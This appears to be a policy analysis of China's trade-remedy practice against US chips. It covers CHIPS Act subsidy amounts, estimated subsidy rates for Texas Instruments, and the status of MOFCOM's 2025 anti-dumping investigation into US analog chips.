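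In January 2014, MOFCOM imposed five-year duties on American solar-grade polysilicon, the purified silicon used in solar cells. pv magazine's *China responds with polysilicon duties* described the move as an apparent tit-for-tat over US duties on Chinese solar products. MOFCOM renewed the subsidy duty in its *Announcement of the Ministry of Commerce No. 2 of 2020*, and again from 14 January 2026 at unchanged rates, according to TaiyangNews' *China Extends Anti-Dumping Duties On US, South Korean Polysilicon*.

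The subsidy duty is 2.1 percent or less, which adds almost nothing to dumping duties of more than 50 percent. It remains in force even though many of the companies on the list no longer make polysilicon, according to pv magazine. OPIS's *China Extends Polysilicon Trade Measures as Industry Seeks to Rebalance* reported that thirteen Chinese producers had requested the latest renewal, arguing that dumping and subsidies could resume if the duties ended. That is the legal test for renewal, and it is very easy to meet when the competitors have nearly left the market.

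### EU dairy

The European Union dairy case shows MOFCOM's more recent practice. In December 2025 it set provisional anti-subsidy duties of 21.9 to 42.7 percent. Seven weeks later it set final duties of 7.4 to 11.7 percent, on trade worth more than $500 million, according to The Cattle Site's *China cuts tariffs on EU dairy imports* (2026). Companies that cooperated but were not sampled received a 9.5 percent rate, China Economic Review's *China imposes anti-subsidy tariffs on EU dairy* reported.

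The dairy rates fell by about two-thirds or more between the provisional and final rulings. Investigators often correct provisional rates after companies comment on them, but rarely by this much. In the chicken case, no American company's subsidy rate changed by more than 1.3 percentage points between the same stages. China Economic Review suggested that China may have cut the dairy rates to spare consumers or ease tensions with the EU. That is plausible, since China had opened the dairy case in response to EU duties on Chinese electric cars, but better evidence from the exporters could also explain some of the cut.

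MOFCOM's disclosure seems to have improved. The European Commission had the final calculations more than a week before the ruling, according to The Dairy Site's *China trims proposed anti-subsidy duties on EU dairy* (2026). The injury finding looks more familiar. Geopolitechs' *China to impose tariffs of up to 11.7% on EU dairy products* summarizes MOFCOM's evidence as falling prices, low capacity use, rising stocks and a swing from profit to loss. Chinese prices fell every year from 2022, but the EU supplied only 24 to 35 percent of the imports in question, according to Caixin Global's *China to Impose Anti-Subsidy Tariffs of Up to 11.7% on EU Dairy* (2026). A WTO panel would want to know how MOFCOM had separated the effect of imports from other countries. The Commission called the duties unwarranted.

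### Challenging the subsidy itself

In March 2024, China filed a WTO complaint (DS623) against tax credits in the Inflation Reduction Act, the US climate law of 2022. The WTO set up a panel that September, according to South Centre's *IRA Panel Ruling and the Crisis of WTO Reform* (2026), and the panel ruled for China on 30 January 2026.

The WTO panel faulted a bonus that gave clean-energy projects a larger tax credit if they used enough American-made goods, which put Chinese equipment at a disadvantage, according to pv magazine's *WTO finds US clean energy tax credits violate trade rules* (2026). China had also challenged a credit for electric cars, but dropped that claim after the United States abolished the credit in July 2025. The panel found that the remaining measures broke the rule against treating imports worse than domestic goods and were prohibited subsidies, according to KPMG's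 *WTO finds U.S. energy tax credits under Inflation Reduction Act violate trade* (2026). Because the SCM Agreement bans subsidies that depend on the use of domestic goods, China did not have to prove that its companies had lost sales.

The same argument would not work against a grant or tax credit that a chipmaker gets simply for building a factory in the United States. The agreement allows such aid unless it harms another country's interests, so China would have to prove harm. That would require much the same evidence on prices and causes that MOFCOM has struggled to provide in its own cases.

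### What a WTO ruling is worth now

The panel recommended that Washington withdraw the bonus credits by 1 October 2026, according to ARY News' *WTO panel backs China in case against US clean energy subsidies* (2026). The United States appealed in February, according to The Daily Star's *US appeals WTO ruling in dispute by China over clean energy subsidies*. The Appellate Body still has too few members to hear cases, because the United States has blocked new appointments. WTO rules bar member countries from adopting a panel report while an appeal is pending. An unadopted report does not bind the losing side or entitle the winner to retaliate, so the October deadline had no legal force. USTR said the panel report confirmed its doubts about the WTO's ability to regulate trade.

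In 2023 China also appealed a panel ruling against its retaliatory duties on American goods, and that case has been stuck since. China and the EU, however, both belong to an interim arrangement that sends appeals to arbitrators, so a ruling on the dairy duties could become final even if one side appealed. In the chip dispute with the US, an appeal by the losing side would keep a ruling from becoming final.

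### Implications for a chip subsidy case

Judging by these earlier cases, MOFCOM would find it easier to show that American chipmakers received subsidies than that the subsidies caused harm. CHIPS Act awards are public, so a petition could easily include stronger evidence of subsidies than there was in the steel case, as long as it tied each program to a current benefit for the chips under investigation.

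Average prices would be even less reliable for chips than they were for steel. One shipment can contain parts that cost a few cents and parts that cost several dollars, so MOFCOM would have to compare similar parts sold at the same stage of distribution. It would also have to account for China's new capacity and for imports from other countries, both of which it handled badly in the steel case.

A subsidy duty on American chips might well be too small to matter much. In China's four earlier cases against US subsidies, companies that cooperated paid duties of 0 to 12.9 percent. Companies that did not cooperate in the chicken case paid 30.3 percent, so an American chipmaker has good reason to answer MOFCOM's questionnaire even if it considers the semiconductor investigation political.

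If MOFCOM repeated its earlier mistakes, the WTO would offer American companies little help. The steel dispute took two years from the first US complaint to the appeal ruling, and China kept the duties even after that. Today China could appeal and leave the case unresolved, so how long a chip duty lasted would depend mainly on what Washington and Beijing could agree.

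## The US subsidies and how much reaches mature-node chips

Most US chip subsidies support advanced chips. Only about a tenth of the CHIPS Act's manufacturing awards went to mature-node and mid-range chips, and Texas Instruments, the largest US analog chipmaker, had received none of its grant by the end of 2024. Mature-node producers benefit much more from a tax credit for building chip factories than from these awards, and the credit is the strongest support for the Chinese complaint.

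### The money by type

The CHIPS Act provided $52.7 billion, according to Verdict's report on the Chinese announcement. The US Commerce Department manages $50 billion of it, with $39 billion for factories and $11 billion for research, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Semiconductors* (2026). The tax credit is in addition to the $52.7 billion and has no fixed budget.

The table combines figures from GAO and the Congressional Research Service report *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026).

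| Type of aid | Size | Latest position |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing grants | Most of the $39 billion | $31.7 billion awarded by mid-July 2026; $13.1 billion paid by April 2026 |
| Loans | Up to $6 billion of the $39 billion at first | $5.5 billion to two companies by January 2025; $1.3 billion to a third since |
| Research | $11 billion | $7.8 billion of early awards canceled; new awards to individual companies |
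| Factory tax credit | 25 percent of qualifying costs, or 35 percent from 2026 | Construction must begin before the end of 2026 |
| Share purchases | 9.9 percent of Intel for $8.9 billion | Stakes now a common condition of new awards |
| State and local aid | No single total | Varies by state and project |

Grant money arrives slowly because Commerce pays only after a company reaches an agreed milestone, such as finishing a building, installing equipment or producing a minimum number of chips. A company that misses the final deadline for a milestone loses that payment, and one that fails to finish the project in time may have to return earlier payments. Of the $13.1 billion that Commerce had paid by April 2026, $7.865 billion went to Intel under a special deal. The other companies together had received about $5.2 billion, a little over a fifth of what Commerce had awarded them.

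President Trump asked Congress in March 2025 to abolish the CHIPS Act. Congress instead raised the tax credit that July, and Commerce renegotiated some of the awards. As of July 2026, the Congressional Research Service had found no manufacturing award that the government had publicly withdrawn or reduced. The law provided new money for factories only through fiscal year 2026, which ended on 30 September.

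The tax credit returns part of the cost of building and equipping a chip factory. On $1 billion of qualifying equipment, a company gets $250 million at the original rate and $350 million at the new one, which applies to factories and equipment that enter service after 31 December 2025. Companies do not have to compete for the credit or negotiate with Commerce, and both old and new manufacturing processes qualify.

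### Intel and the government's shares

Intel won a grant of about $7.9 billion for its factories in November 2024. In August 2025 the government agreed to release $8.9 billion in return for 9.9 percent of the company. That included $5.7 billion still unpaid from the factory grant and $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a Defense Department program to secure chips for national security. Intel had therefore received about $2.2 billion of the factory grant before it gave up any shares.

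Commerce also dropped Intel's remaining milestones and treated all six of Intel's projects as complete once the company had spent as much as the grant was worth. Intel had already spent that much when it signed the deal, although by then it had postponed the opening of its planned Ohio factory from 2026 to 2030.

MOFCOM could count the entire $8.9 billion as a benefit if it read the Chinese rule on share purchases literally, though the WTO's private-investor test could give a much smaller figure. Verdict named Intel as a company the investigation might affect, but most of Intel's subsidies support advanced chips and should not count in a case on mature-node chips.

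### Research money and the position in late 2026

Research funding has changed more than any other part of the program. Commerce canceled $7.4 billion in awards to Natcast, a nonprofit that was setting up a national chip research center, along with some smaller awards. By mid-2026, Commerce had spent about $507 million, or 5 percent of the research budget, according to GAO. It now makes deals with individual companies and generally asks for shares in return.

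In May and June 2026 it made three final awards on these terms, worth $900 million in total. The largest, $500 million, went to SandboxAQ to develop new chipmaking materials with AI. Commerce also announced these deals in 2026:

- **May:** Commerce signed letters of intent worth $2.013 billion with nine quantum computing companies, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 9 Companies* (2026), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce agency that runs the program.
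- **July:** It signed letters worth $874 million with seven companies for research on computing hardware, as announced in NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 7 Companies*. GlobalFoundries, a contract manufacturer that makes many mature-node chips, would get up to $300 million, according to Nazzaro (2026), in *Commerce Department quietly announces 7 new equity stakes in private companies*.
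- **October:** It signed letters worth up to $389 million with four companies working on power chips and materials.
- **November:** It finalized an award of up to $38 million to the quantum computing company Diraq, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with Diraq* (2026).

Evertiq's *US to provide up to $389 million in CHIPS awards* (2026) lists four awards in the October round. The fusion energy companies Helion and Commonwealth Fusion Systems would get up to $175 million and $85 million respectively, mainly for power chips and other electronics for fusion machines. Vertical Semiconductor would get up to $73 million for gallium nitride chips that deliver power to advanced computers, and Sibelco up to $56 million for the very pure quartz that chipmaking equipment requires. The government would take a minority stake in each company, according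 to Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD, 4 şirketin çip ve kritik malzeme çalışmalarına 389 milyon dolar destek*.

The October headlines described these sums as awards or support, but a letter of intent comes before a final award, and the government pays nothing at that stage. Power chips rarely need small transistors, so some of the work is closer to the mature-node market than quantum computing is. But the money is for future products, so it could not have lowered the price of chips that US companies were selling in China in 2024.

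### State and local aid

State aid is harder to add up because each state has its own programs. New York has six federally funded chip factory projects, with federal awards of up to $4.9 billion. The state has also put $200 million into training centers for advanced manufacturing. An investigator would struggle to assign the training money to any chip, because the centers train workers for many employers and for other industries. A tax reduction for a single factory would be easier to count. Commerce considered other incentives when it set its own grants, so some state aid may have replaced federal money rather than added to it.

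### Advanced chips and mature-node chips

By the end of January 2025, Commerce had awarded 19 companies up to $30.7 billion for 40 projects, not counting loans. According to the Congressional Research Service, about 59 percent of that money was for the most advanced logic chips, which process data, and about 20 percent was for the most advanced memory chips. Another 10 percent, or about $3.1 billion, was for "current generation and mature-node chips". The rest went largely to materials, packaging and other parts of the supply chain.

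The 10 percent figure somewhat overstates the mature-node share, because it includes current-generation chips, which can be newer than 28 nanometers. Texas Instruments and GlobalFoundries account for nearly all of it. The table shows their awards and those of other makers of analog, power or other mature-node chips.

| Company | Amount (up to) | Purpose | Final award announced | Grant money paid |
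|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas Instruments | $1.61 billion | Three factories in Texas and Utah | 20 December 2024 | $75 million by the end of 2025 |
| GlobalFoundries | $1.59 billion | Factory expansion, mainly in New York | 20 November 2024 | Not listed by company in GAO's report |
| Bosch | $225 million | Silicon carbide power chips in California | By mid-July 2026 | Not listed by company in GAO's report |
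| Polar Semiconductor | $123 million | Power and sensor chips in Minnesota | 24 September 2024 | Not listed by company in GAO's report |
| Microchip | $162 million proposed | Factories in Colorado and Oregon | None by mid-July 2026 | None |
| Analog Devices | $105 million proposed | Factories at several US sites | None by mid-July 2026 | None |
| onsemi | None | | | None |
| Broadcom | None | | | None |

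Microchip and Analog Devices have only preliminary agreements, which set out proposed terms but do not guarantee a grant. Microchip signed one in January 2024 and still had no final award two and a half years later. Commerce announced the Analog Devices agreement on 16 January 2025, the same day MOFCOM responded to the Chinese chipmakers. Wolfspeed, which makes silicon carbide power chips, had a much larger proposed grant of $750 million but also had no final award.

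China's September 2025 dumping case named four US suppliers: Texas Instruments, Analog Devices, Broadcom and onsemi. Only Texas Instruments had a final manufacturing grant, so a subsidy case based on these grants would have little relevance to the other three. Any of them could still claim the tax credit for qualifying investment in a US factory, though Broadcom has less opportunity because other companies manufacture most of its chips.

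Some in Washington are concerned that mature-node chips receive too little support. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress may want to consider giving them more, because the existing awards favor advanced chips and some large manufacturers plan to cut production of older types.

### A subsidy rate for Texas Instruments

Texas Instruments is the best test of the Chinese complaint because it has the largest grant of any US analog chipmaker and uses mature processes for most of its products. When it announced the grant, Texas Instruments (2024) also estimated that it would receive $6 billion to $8 billion from the tax credit, roughly four to five times the grant.

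The credit covers more than the three factories that the grant supports. According to Semiconductor Digest, the company planned to invest more than $18 billion in those factories by the end of the decade. The company estimated its credit at $6 billion or more when the rate was 25 percent, before Congress raised it to 35 percent. A 25 percent credit on $18 billion is $4.5 billion, so the estimate must include other investments.

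The subsidy rate is the benefit for a year divided by the sales it supports, and MOFCOM has to end a case if the rate is below 1 percent. The calculations below use sales and subsidy figures from Texas Instruments' annual report for 2025, and they depend on several assumptions:

- The company eventually receives its full grant of $1.6 billion, and each of ten years gets an equal share, without interest.
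- The aid supports all of the company's sales, which were $17.68 billion in 2025 and $15.64 billion in 2024.
- State and local aid is zero.

| Aid counted | Benefit for the year | Sales year | Subsidy rate | Reaches 1%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full grant over ten years | $160 million | 2025 | 0.90% | No |
| Full grant over ten years | $160 million | 2024 | 1.02% | Yes, barely |
| Grant money paid by the end of 2025, over ten years | $7.5 million | 2025 | 0.04% | No |
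| Full grant and expected tax credits, all over ten years | $760–960 million | 2025 | 4.3–5.4% | Yes |
| Grant over ten years, plus tax credits received in 2025 | $755 million | 2025 | 4.3% | Yes |
| Cost reduction the company reported | $353 million | 2025 | 2.0% | Yes |

The grant alone is so close to the threshold that the result depends on the year chosen. It exceeds the threshold only when annual sales are below $16 billion, as they were in 2024. In the 12 months to June 2026, sales rose to $19.45 billion, according to Texas Instruments' *TI reports second quarter 2026 financial results and shareholder returns* (2026), which would put the rate at about 0.8 percent. MOFCOM could also divide the grant by analog sales only, which were $14.0 billion in 2025, giving a rate of 1.1 percent. That method would be hard to justify if the new factories also make the company's other chips.

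Adding the tax credit raises the rate to well over 1 percent in every version. One of the two highest results comes from spreading the credit over ten years like the grant, since both pay for factories. The other comes from counting it in the year the company receives it, which is the usual practice for tax relief. In 2025 Texas Instruments used $335 million of credit to reduce its tax bill. It also received $335 million in CHIPS Act cash, of which $75 million came from the grant, so the other $260 million was presumably tax credit taken as cash.

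The last row uses Texas Instruments' own accounts. The company subtracts the aid from the recorded cost of its factories, which reduces depreciation, the share of that cost it charges to each year. This lowered its costs by $353 million in 2025. The figure includes both grants and credits, but counts them only as the factories and equipment wear out. It's probably the best guide to how much the subsidies reduced the cost of the chips the company was selling.

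MOFCOM could pursue a case if it counted the tax credit, but even a 5.4 percent duty would add only about four cents to the price of an $0.80 chip.

### Whether the money came too late

The Chinese complaint assumes that the subsidies came before the low prices. If they came after prices fell, they could not have caused the fall in any simple way.

The grants mostly came too late to explain the fall in prices. Commerce announced its first final award, to Polar, on 24 September 2024, which left just over three months for companies to receive any grant money that year. By then prices had already fallen. GlobalFoundries got its award in late November. Texas Instruments got its award on 20 December and received no grant money in 2024. The three factories its grant supports were still under construction, so they could not yet have made any of its chips cheaper. Microchip, Analog Devices, onsemi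 and Broadcom had no final awards.

The tax credit started earlier. *TI reports second quarter 2025 financial results and shareholder returns* shows that Texas Instruments used $588 million of credit to reduce its taxes in 2024, more than half of it in the second quarter. If MOFCOM counted the whole amount in that year, the credit alone would bring the 2024 subsidy rate to 3.8 percent. Measured by lower depreciation, the benefit was $45 million in 2023 (about 0.3 percent of sales) and $159 million in 2024 (1.0 percent).

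That is little room for lower prices. In 2024 the company still kept 58 cents of every dollar of sales after production costs, so it could have cut prices by far more than 1 percent without any subsidy. Depreciation is also a fixed cost, which stays the same however many chips a company sells, so reducing it does not make the next chip cheaper to produce.

The strongest reply is that companies act on money they expect as well as money they have. The tax credit became law in August 2022, and a company planning a factory could include it in the budget. Texas Instruments counted the aid in its accounts before receiving most of it. By the end of 2024, it had reduced the recorded value of its factories and equipment by about $3.1 billion for CHIPS Act aid, while the cash benefit was less than $0.6 billion. A company that expects the government to pay a quarter of its building costs may build more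 and sooner. It may then cut prices before the new factories open, because it needs customers for their output and because manufacturers often keep the same analog chip in a product for years.

There is some evidence that US chip companies acted early. According to a 2026 working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, which the Congressional Research Service summarizes, companies began hiring in anticipation of subsidies as early as June 2021, when the Senate passed a forerunner of the CHIPS Act. That was more than a year before the law and three years before the first award.

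Companies can also delay investment while they wait for a subsidy. GlobalFoundries reportedly held back plans to build a second New York factory until the CHIPS Act passed, and TSMC gave uncertainty over funding as one reason for delaying its second Arizona factory. These delays support the Chinese argument that subsidies affect investment, but a delayed factory adds no chips to the market until it opens.

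The timing of Texas Instruments' expansion leaves unclear whether subsidies prompted it. In early 2026 the company said it was near the end of six years of high capital spending, so the expansion began before the CHIPS Act became law. The company may have planned to build anyway, or it may have expected help, as the hiring study suggests others did. It spent $5.1 billion on factories and equipment in 2023 and $4.8 billion in 2024, but those totals don't show how much it would have spent without the credit.

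MOFCOM could argue that a signed grant counts as a subsidy before the government pays it, because the SCM Agreement's definition includes "potential direct transfers of funds", with loan guarantees as an example. Promised aid would also better support a claim that imports threaten future injury than a claim that they have already caused it, because the new factories will add to supply for years. To attribute price declines up to 2024 to subsidies, though, MOFCOM would have to rely mainly on the tax credit and show that US companies would have built less or charged more without it.

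## The anti-dumping case on US analog chips

The Jiangsu Semiconductor Industry Association, a provincial industry group, petitioned MOFCOM on 23 July 2025, six months after Chinese chipmakers complained about US subsidies. In response, the ministry opened an anti-dumping investigation on 13 September, which was due to end a year later. As of early December 2026, there was no known finding, extension or termination.

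The case probably grew out of the January complaint, but no official document connects the two. Both concerned cheap American mature-node chips, and Fortune's *China starts probes targeting US semiconductor sector* (2025) mentioned the complaint when it reported the opening of the case. MOFCOM's statement on the opening began with US export controls and mentioned neither the complaint nor US subsidies. The companies that complained in January are unknown, so it is unclear whether they backed the petition.

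On the same day, MOFCOM opened its anti-discrimination investigation of US measures against China's chip industry. That investigation covers the CHIPS Act, but only the act's limits on companies' business and investment in China, according to a commentary by the law firm Han Kun (2025). Neither investigation therefore dealt with the subsidies at the center of the January complaint.

| Step in the dumping case | Date or period |
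|---|---|
| Petition | 23 July 2025 |
| Opening | 13 September 2025 |
| Last day to register | 3 October 2025 |
| Questionnaires issued | 22 October 2025 |
| Answers due | 28 November 2025 |
| Sales examined for dumping | January to December 2024 |
| Period examined for injury | January 2022 to December 2024 |
| Original deadline | 13 September 2026 |
| Latest deadline if extended | 13 March 2027 |

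### The products

The case covers two kinds of analog chip, commodity interface chips and gate drivers, made with processes of 40 nanometers and above. Both are cheap parts. Cars, industrial equipment and power electronics use them widely, according to an analysis by the investment research firm Bernstein reported by 陳 (2025).

An interface chip lets one part of a machine exchange data with another. Bernstein's examples are transceivers (chips that both send and receive) for two common standards: CAN, which connects the control units in a car, and RS-485, which connects industrial equipment. A transceiver sends a processor's ones and zeros as a difference in voltage between two wires. Electrical noise from a nearby motor tends to disturb both wires equally, so the difference survives and the receiving chip can recover the data.

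A gate driver controls a power transistor, an electronic switch for large currents. The transistor turns on or off depending on the voltage at its control terminal, called the gate. A processor's output is too weak to switch the transistor quickly, and slow switching wastes energy as heat. The gate driver receives the processor's signal and gives the gate a short, strong burst of current. In an electric car, gate drivers do this thousands of times a second for the transistors that supply the motor. Isolated gate drivers also keep the motor's high voltage away from the processor, and multi-channel ones control several transistors at once.

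The 40-nanometer threshold is stricter than the usual definition of mature-node chips, which starts at 28 nanometers. The consultancy Sinolytics argued that the threshold matches what Chinese factories make well and so limits disruption at home. That may be the reason for the stricter threshold, but interface chips and gate drivers rarely need newer processes, so a 28-nanometer threshold would probably have covered nearly the same products.

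The products share tariff code 8542.39.90, according to the Office of Trade Remedy Compliance. The code is a residual category that also includes many other chips, so its import figures are of little use in this case. Customs officers would have to identify the chips under investigation from their descriptions before charging a duty.

### The companies

The association's petition named Texas Instruments, Analog Devices, Broadcom and onsemi, according to GMT8 Press' *Jiangsu Semiconductor Association* (2025). But the investigation covers all US-origin imports of these products, whoever sells them.

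Bernstein estimated that the products made up 11.4 percent of revenue at Texas Instruments, 10.2 percent at onsemi and 7.8 percent at Analog Devices. Because Texas Instruments and onsemi make only about 20 percent of their sales in China, Bernstein put the possible loss at a low single-digit percentage of revenue. If Texas Instruments sells the same mix of products in China as elsewhere, about 2.3 percent of its revenue (11.4 percent of 20 percent) is at risk, or roughly $360 million based on 2024 revenue.

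The real figure could be lower, because an American company's chips do not always count as American. In April 2025 the China Semiconductor Industry Association told importers to declare a chip's origin as the location of the factory that processed the silicon wafer. As Han Kun explains, packaging or testing the chip in another country does not change its origin. Texas Instruments has wafer factories outside the United States, in Germany, Japan and China, so it could avoid some duties by supplying Chinese customers from those. The case may barely affect Broadcom, since many of its outside manufacturers are in Asia.

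Changing the chip itself would be riskier. In September 2025 MOFCOM extended its duties on one type of US optical fiber to a closely related type, after finding that exporters had altered the specifications slightly to avoid the duties. It was China's first case of this kind. A US chipmaker that made small changes to a gate driver to take it outside the product definition could face the same response.

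### The questionnaires

On 22 October 2025 MOFCOM issued separate questionnaires for foreign producers and exporters, Chinese producers, and Chinese importers. Recipients had 37 days to answer, according to *Chinese Commerce Ministry distributes questionnaires for anti-dumping probe* (2025), a notice from CCPIT, China's trade promotion council.

The ministry wanted details of the US companies' sales in China and a comparison of their costs and profits on the chips in China and the United States. Bloomberg Law's *China Seeks Sensitive Data From US Firms in Semiconductor Probe* (2025) described the information as sensitive. It is probably sensitive because a customer that knew a chip cost 12 cents to make would bargain harder over a price of 40 cents, and a Chinese competitor could work out which products it could profitably undercut. Companies might also worry about giving the data to a ministry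 that negotiates with Washington and supports their Chinese rivals.

The request was normal for a dumping case, though. An investigator needs sales records to compare prices in two markets, and cost data to determine whether the home sales were profitable. The US Commerce Department asks foreign exporters for the same kind of information. MOFCOM sees the figures, but Chinese rules let a company request confidential treatment, which should keep them from competitors. The company must also supply a summary that the other parties can read.

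A company that refused would take a large risk, because MOFCOM could then rely on the petition, which alleged a very high dumping margin.

### How to calculate a dumping margin

To find the dumping margin, an investigator divides the gap between the normal value and the export price by the export price. Most of the work is making the two prices comparable. Suppose a US company sells a gate driver at home for $0.60 and in China for $0.44. The home price includes $0.10 for delivery and selling costs, while the Chinese price includes only $0.04. Subtracting those costs gives factory-gate prices of $0.50 and $0.40, so the dumping margin is $0.10 ÷ $0.40, or 25 percent. If the investigator had compared the original prices, the margin would have been 36 percent.

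Order size can distort the result much more. Chipmakers often give large discounts for volume, so a small workshop can pay several times what a carmaker pays for the same part. Suppose the company charges $0.80 per chip for an order of a hundred and $0.20 per chip for an order of a million, in both countries. Comparing the small-order price in the United States with the bulk price in China would give a dumping margin of 300 percent, even though the company was not dumping.

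### The margin the petitioners alleged

The association alleged a dumping margin of more than 300 percent, according to GMT8 Press. TrendForce's *China Opens Analog Chip Dumping Probe Against TI, Broadcom and Others* (2025) gave the same figure in its headline. A margin that high means the normal value was more than four times the Chinese price, so a chip sold for $0.20 in China would have a normal value above $0.80.

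How the association reached this figure is unclear. MOFCOM's statement on the opening of the investigation did not repeat the figure, but cited the association's evidence that imports had risen while their prices fell. Falling prices do not establish dumping, because prices may have fallen just as much in the United States. Petitioners seldom have access to a competitor's sales records, so they usually rely on public price lists, distributors' quotes and average import values. If the association did so, its figure would be nearly worthless unless it adjusted for order size and differences between parts.

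The figure is an allegation that MOFCOM would have to test against the companies' records. In its earlier cases on American steel, chicken, cars and polysilicon, it set dumping duties of 2 to 57 percent, apart from the higher rates for companies that did not register. But China charges much higher duties, of 254.4 to 267.4 percent, on n-propanol from the United States, and it renewed them for five years in November 2026, according to People's Daily's *China to extend anti-dumping, anti-subsidy tariffs on US NPA imports* (2026).

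A 300 percent duty would raise the cost of a $0.20 chip to $0.80, and most Chinese buyers would look elsewhere. Tom's Hardware's *China launches anti-dumping probe into U.S. analog chips* said duties could lead factories to pay more, buy Chinese chips or turn to suppliers in other countries. Switching chips might require them to redesign a circuit board. A new chip for a car part would also need testing, which can take longer than the redesign.

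Bernstein listed several Chinese companies that could benefit, including Novosense, 3Peak and SG Micro. Novosense is based in Suzhou, in Jiangsu, which may help explain why a provincial association brought the case. However, no public account identifies the producers behind the petition. Bernstein also compared the case with the polysilicon case, after which China's solar industry expanded rapidly and came to dominate the market. The comparison probably overstates the effect of the duties, since cheap power, public support and huge domestic demand for solar panels also helped Chinese producers grow.

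### The status of the case

MOFCOM was due to finish the investigation by 13 September 2026, or by 13 March 2027 if special circumstances justified an extension. No announcement of an extension, suspension, termination, preliminary finding or final finding has turned up, though the ministry's case files could contain an unreported notice.

The trackers that follow such cases do not establish the outcome of this one. Digital Policy Alert lists nothing after the deadline for questionnaire answers. Global Trade Alert gives no date for a duty taking effect, but it last updated its entry on the day the case opened.

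MOFCOM's handling of two other cases from the same period is more informative. It opened a dumping case on Canadian pea starch on 12 August 2025, a month before the chip case, and announced an extension to 12 February 2027 shortly before the first deadline. It opened a case on pecans from Mexico and the United States on 25 September 2025, 12 days after the chip case. A Shenzhen trade bulletin of 17 August 2026 reported a preliminary finding on the pecans, and on 10 September MOFCOM extended the case to 25 March 2027, citing its complexity.

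If the chip case had followed the same course, an extension notice would have appeared by mid-September 2026. News organizations would probably have reported it, since chips attract far more attention than pecans. The lack of such reports suggests that the case did not proceed normally, but it is unclear whether MOFCOM stopped work, ended the case or let the deadline pass.

The US statement that China would end its chip investigations does not show that MOFCOM ended this one. China's Anti-dumping Regulations require the ministry to publish any termination. They allow it to end a case if the petitioner withdraws, if the evidence is insufficient or if it considers continuing inappropriate, which gives it ample legal room to drop a case for diplomatic reasons. The questionnaire deadline fell four weeks after the truce, but it does not show that work continued, because MOFCOM had set the date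 before Presidents Trump and Xi met.

MOFCOM has meanwhile kept applying anti-dumping law to the chip supply chain. In September 2026 it required importers of Japanese dichlorosilane, a chipmaking chemical, to pay deposits of up to 99.2 percent (Stan, 2026, *China hits Japanese chip chemical with 99.2% duty*). An affirmative preliminary finding on analog chips could have led to similar deposits well before the final deadline, but there is no sign that importers have had to pay any.

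### Why the industry may have chosen a dumping case

No public statement explains why the association alleged dumping but not subsidies. It could have alleged both, since MOFCOM had investigated both in each of those four earlier cases. The association therefore probably left subsidies out deliberately, and the likely reasons below are inferences.

The potential duty is the most obvious one. By the earlier estimates, the subsidy rate for Texas Instruments would be about 5 percent at most, even if MOFCOM counted the factory tax credit. The alleged dumping margin is about 60 times as high, so a duty set at even a tenth of it would protect Chinese producers better than the full subsidy duty. Subsidy duties can be larger, such as the 34.2 to 37.7 percent China charges on American n-propanol, but its dumping duties on the same chemical are about seven times as high.

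A dumping case also covers more of the companies, since only Texas Instruments had a final CHIPS Act grant. In a subsidy case, the association would have had to rely on the tax credit and work out how much each company had received, whereas a dumping case required evidence of low prices in 2024, whatever the cause. Chen (2026), in *Texas Instruments sees China EV surge and rising analog prices*, reported the company's first analog price increases in years, but increases in 2026 would not change a dumping margin based on 2024 sales.

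Diplomacy may have mattered too. A subsidy case would have required consultations with Washington first, and MOFCOM opened the chip case just before trade talks in Madrid. A subsidy case would also have invited questions about China's own support for its chipmakers. The provincial industry association that filed the petition did not necessarily care about either issue, but the ministry may have discussed the petition with the association before it was filed.

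However, the dumping case had a disadvantage for the industry. If US companies charged equally low prices at home and still made a profit, the case could fail without testing the January complaint.

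## Did US chips harm Chinese chipmakers?

Cheap American chips probably hurt some Chinese analog chipmakers in 2023 and 2024, mainly those that sold simple parts and competed on price. There is much weaker evidence that US subsidies made those chips cheap. Prices fell mostly because the pandemic chip shortage turned into a glut and because Texas Instruments tried to win back Chinese customers. By the second half of 2026, the company was raising its prices.

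The January 2025 complaint claimed that subsidies caused low prices and that those prices hurt Chinese chipmakers. MOFCOM could impose a countervailing duty without fully proving that subsidies caused the low prices.

### The petition's figures

The most detailed figures come from the Jiangsu association's anti-dumping petition and cover only interface chips and gate drivers. When MOFCOM opened the case, it repeated two of them, a 37 percent rise in imports and a 52 percent fall in import prices, but called them the applicant's preliminary evidence. TrendForce collected the other figures from the Chinese news outlets Yicai and ijiwei.

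| Measure | 2022 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imports from the United States | 1.159 billion chips | 1.59 billion chips | +37% |
| Average price of those imports | | | −52% |
| US share of China's imports | 47.8% | 62.1% | +14.3 points |
| US share of the Chinese market | | | 41% on average over three years |
| Texas Instruments CAN transceiver | 2.10 yuan | 1.13 yuan | −46% |
| Texas Instruments isolated gate driver | | | −50% |
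| Texas Instruments non-isolated gate driver | | | −53% |

Like the averages in the electrical steel case, the average import price falls if buyers switch to cheaper parts, even if no part's price changes. But the prices of the three Texas Instruments chips, each the same product throughout, fell by nearly as much as the average. This suggests that most of the fall came from lower prices for the same parts, although three chips are a tiny sample and whoever chose them may have looked for large declines.

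A bigger problem is that the petition's data start in 2022. Early that year, chips were scarce and many buyers were paying far more than usual, so a comparison that starts then would show a steep fall even if prices had only returned to normal. Figures from 2019 would show how much of the fall went beyond that.

The price figures also fit poorly with the dumping margins the association alleged, 302 percent for interface chips and 459 percent for gate drivers. If prices had been equal in both countries in 2022 and only the Chinese price had then fallen by 52 percent, the margin would be about 108 percent. With the same fall, a margin of 302 percent would require the US price to have been almost twice the Chinese one in 2022. Different order sizes could produce such a gap without any dumping.

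### Where the US gains came from

A share of imports shows only how foreign suppliers did against each other, but TrendForce treated the rising US share as a loss for Chinese producers. If the petition's shares are based on the number of chips rather than their value, China's total imports of these products grew by only about 6 percent, from 2.42 billion to 2.56 billion chips. Imports from the United States rose by about 430 million chips, while those from other countries fell by about 300 million, or roughly two-thirds of the US gain.

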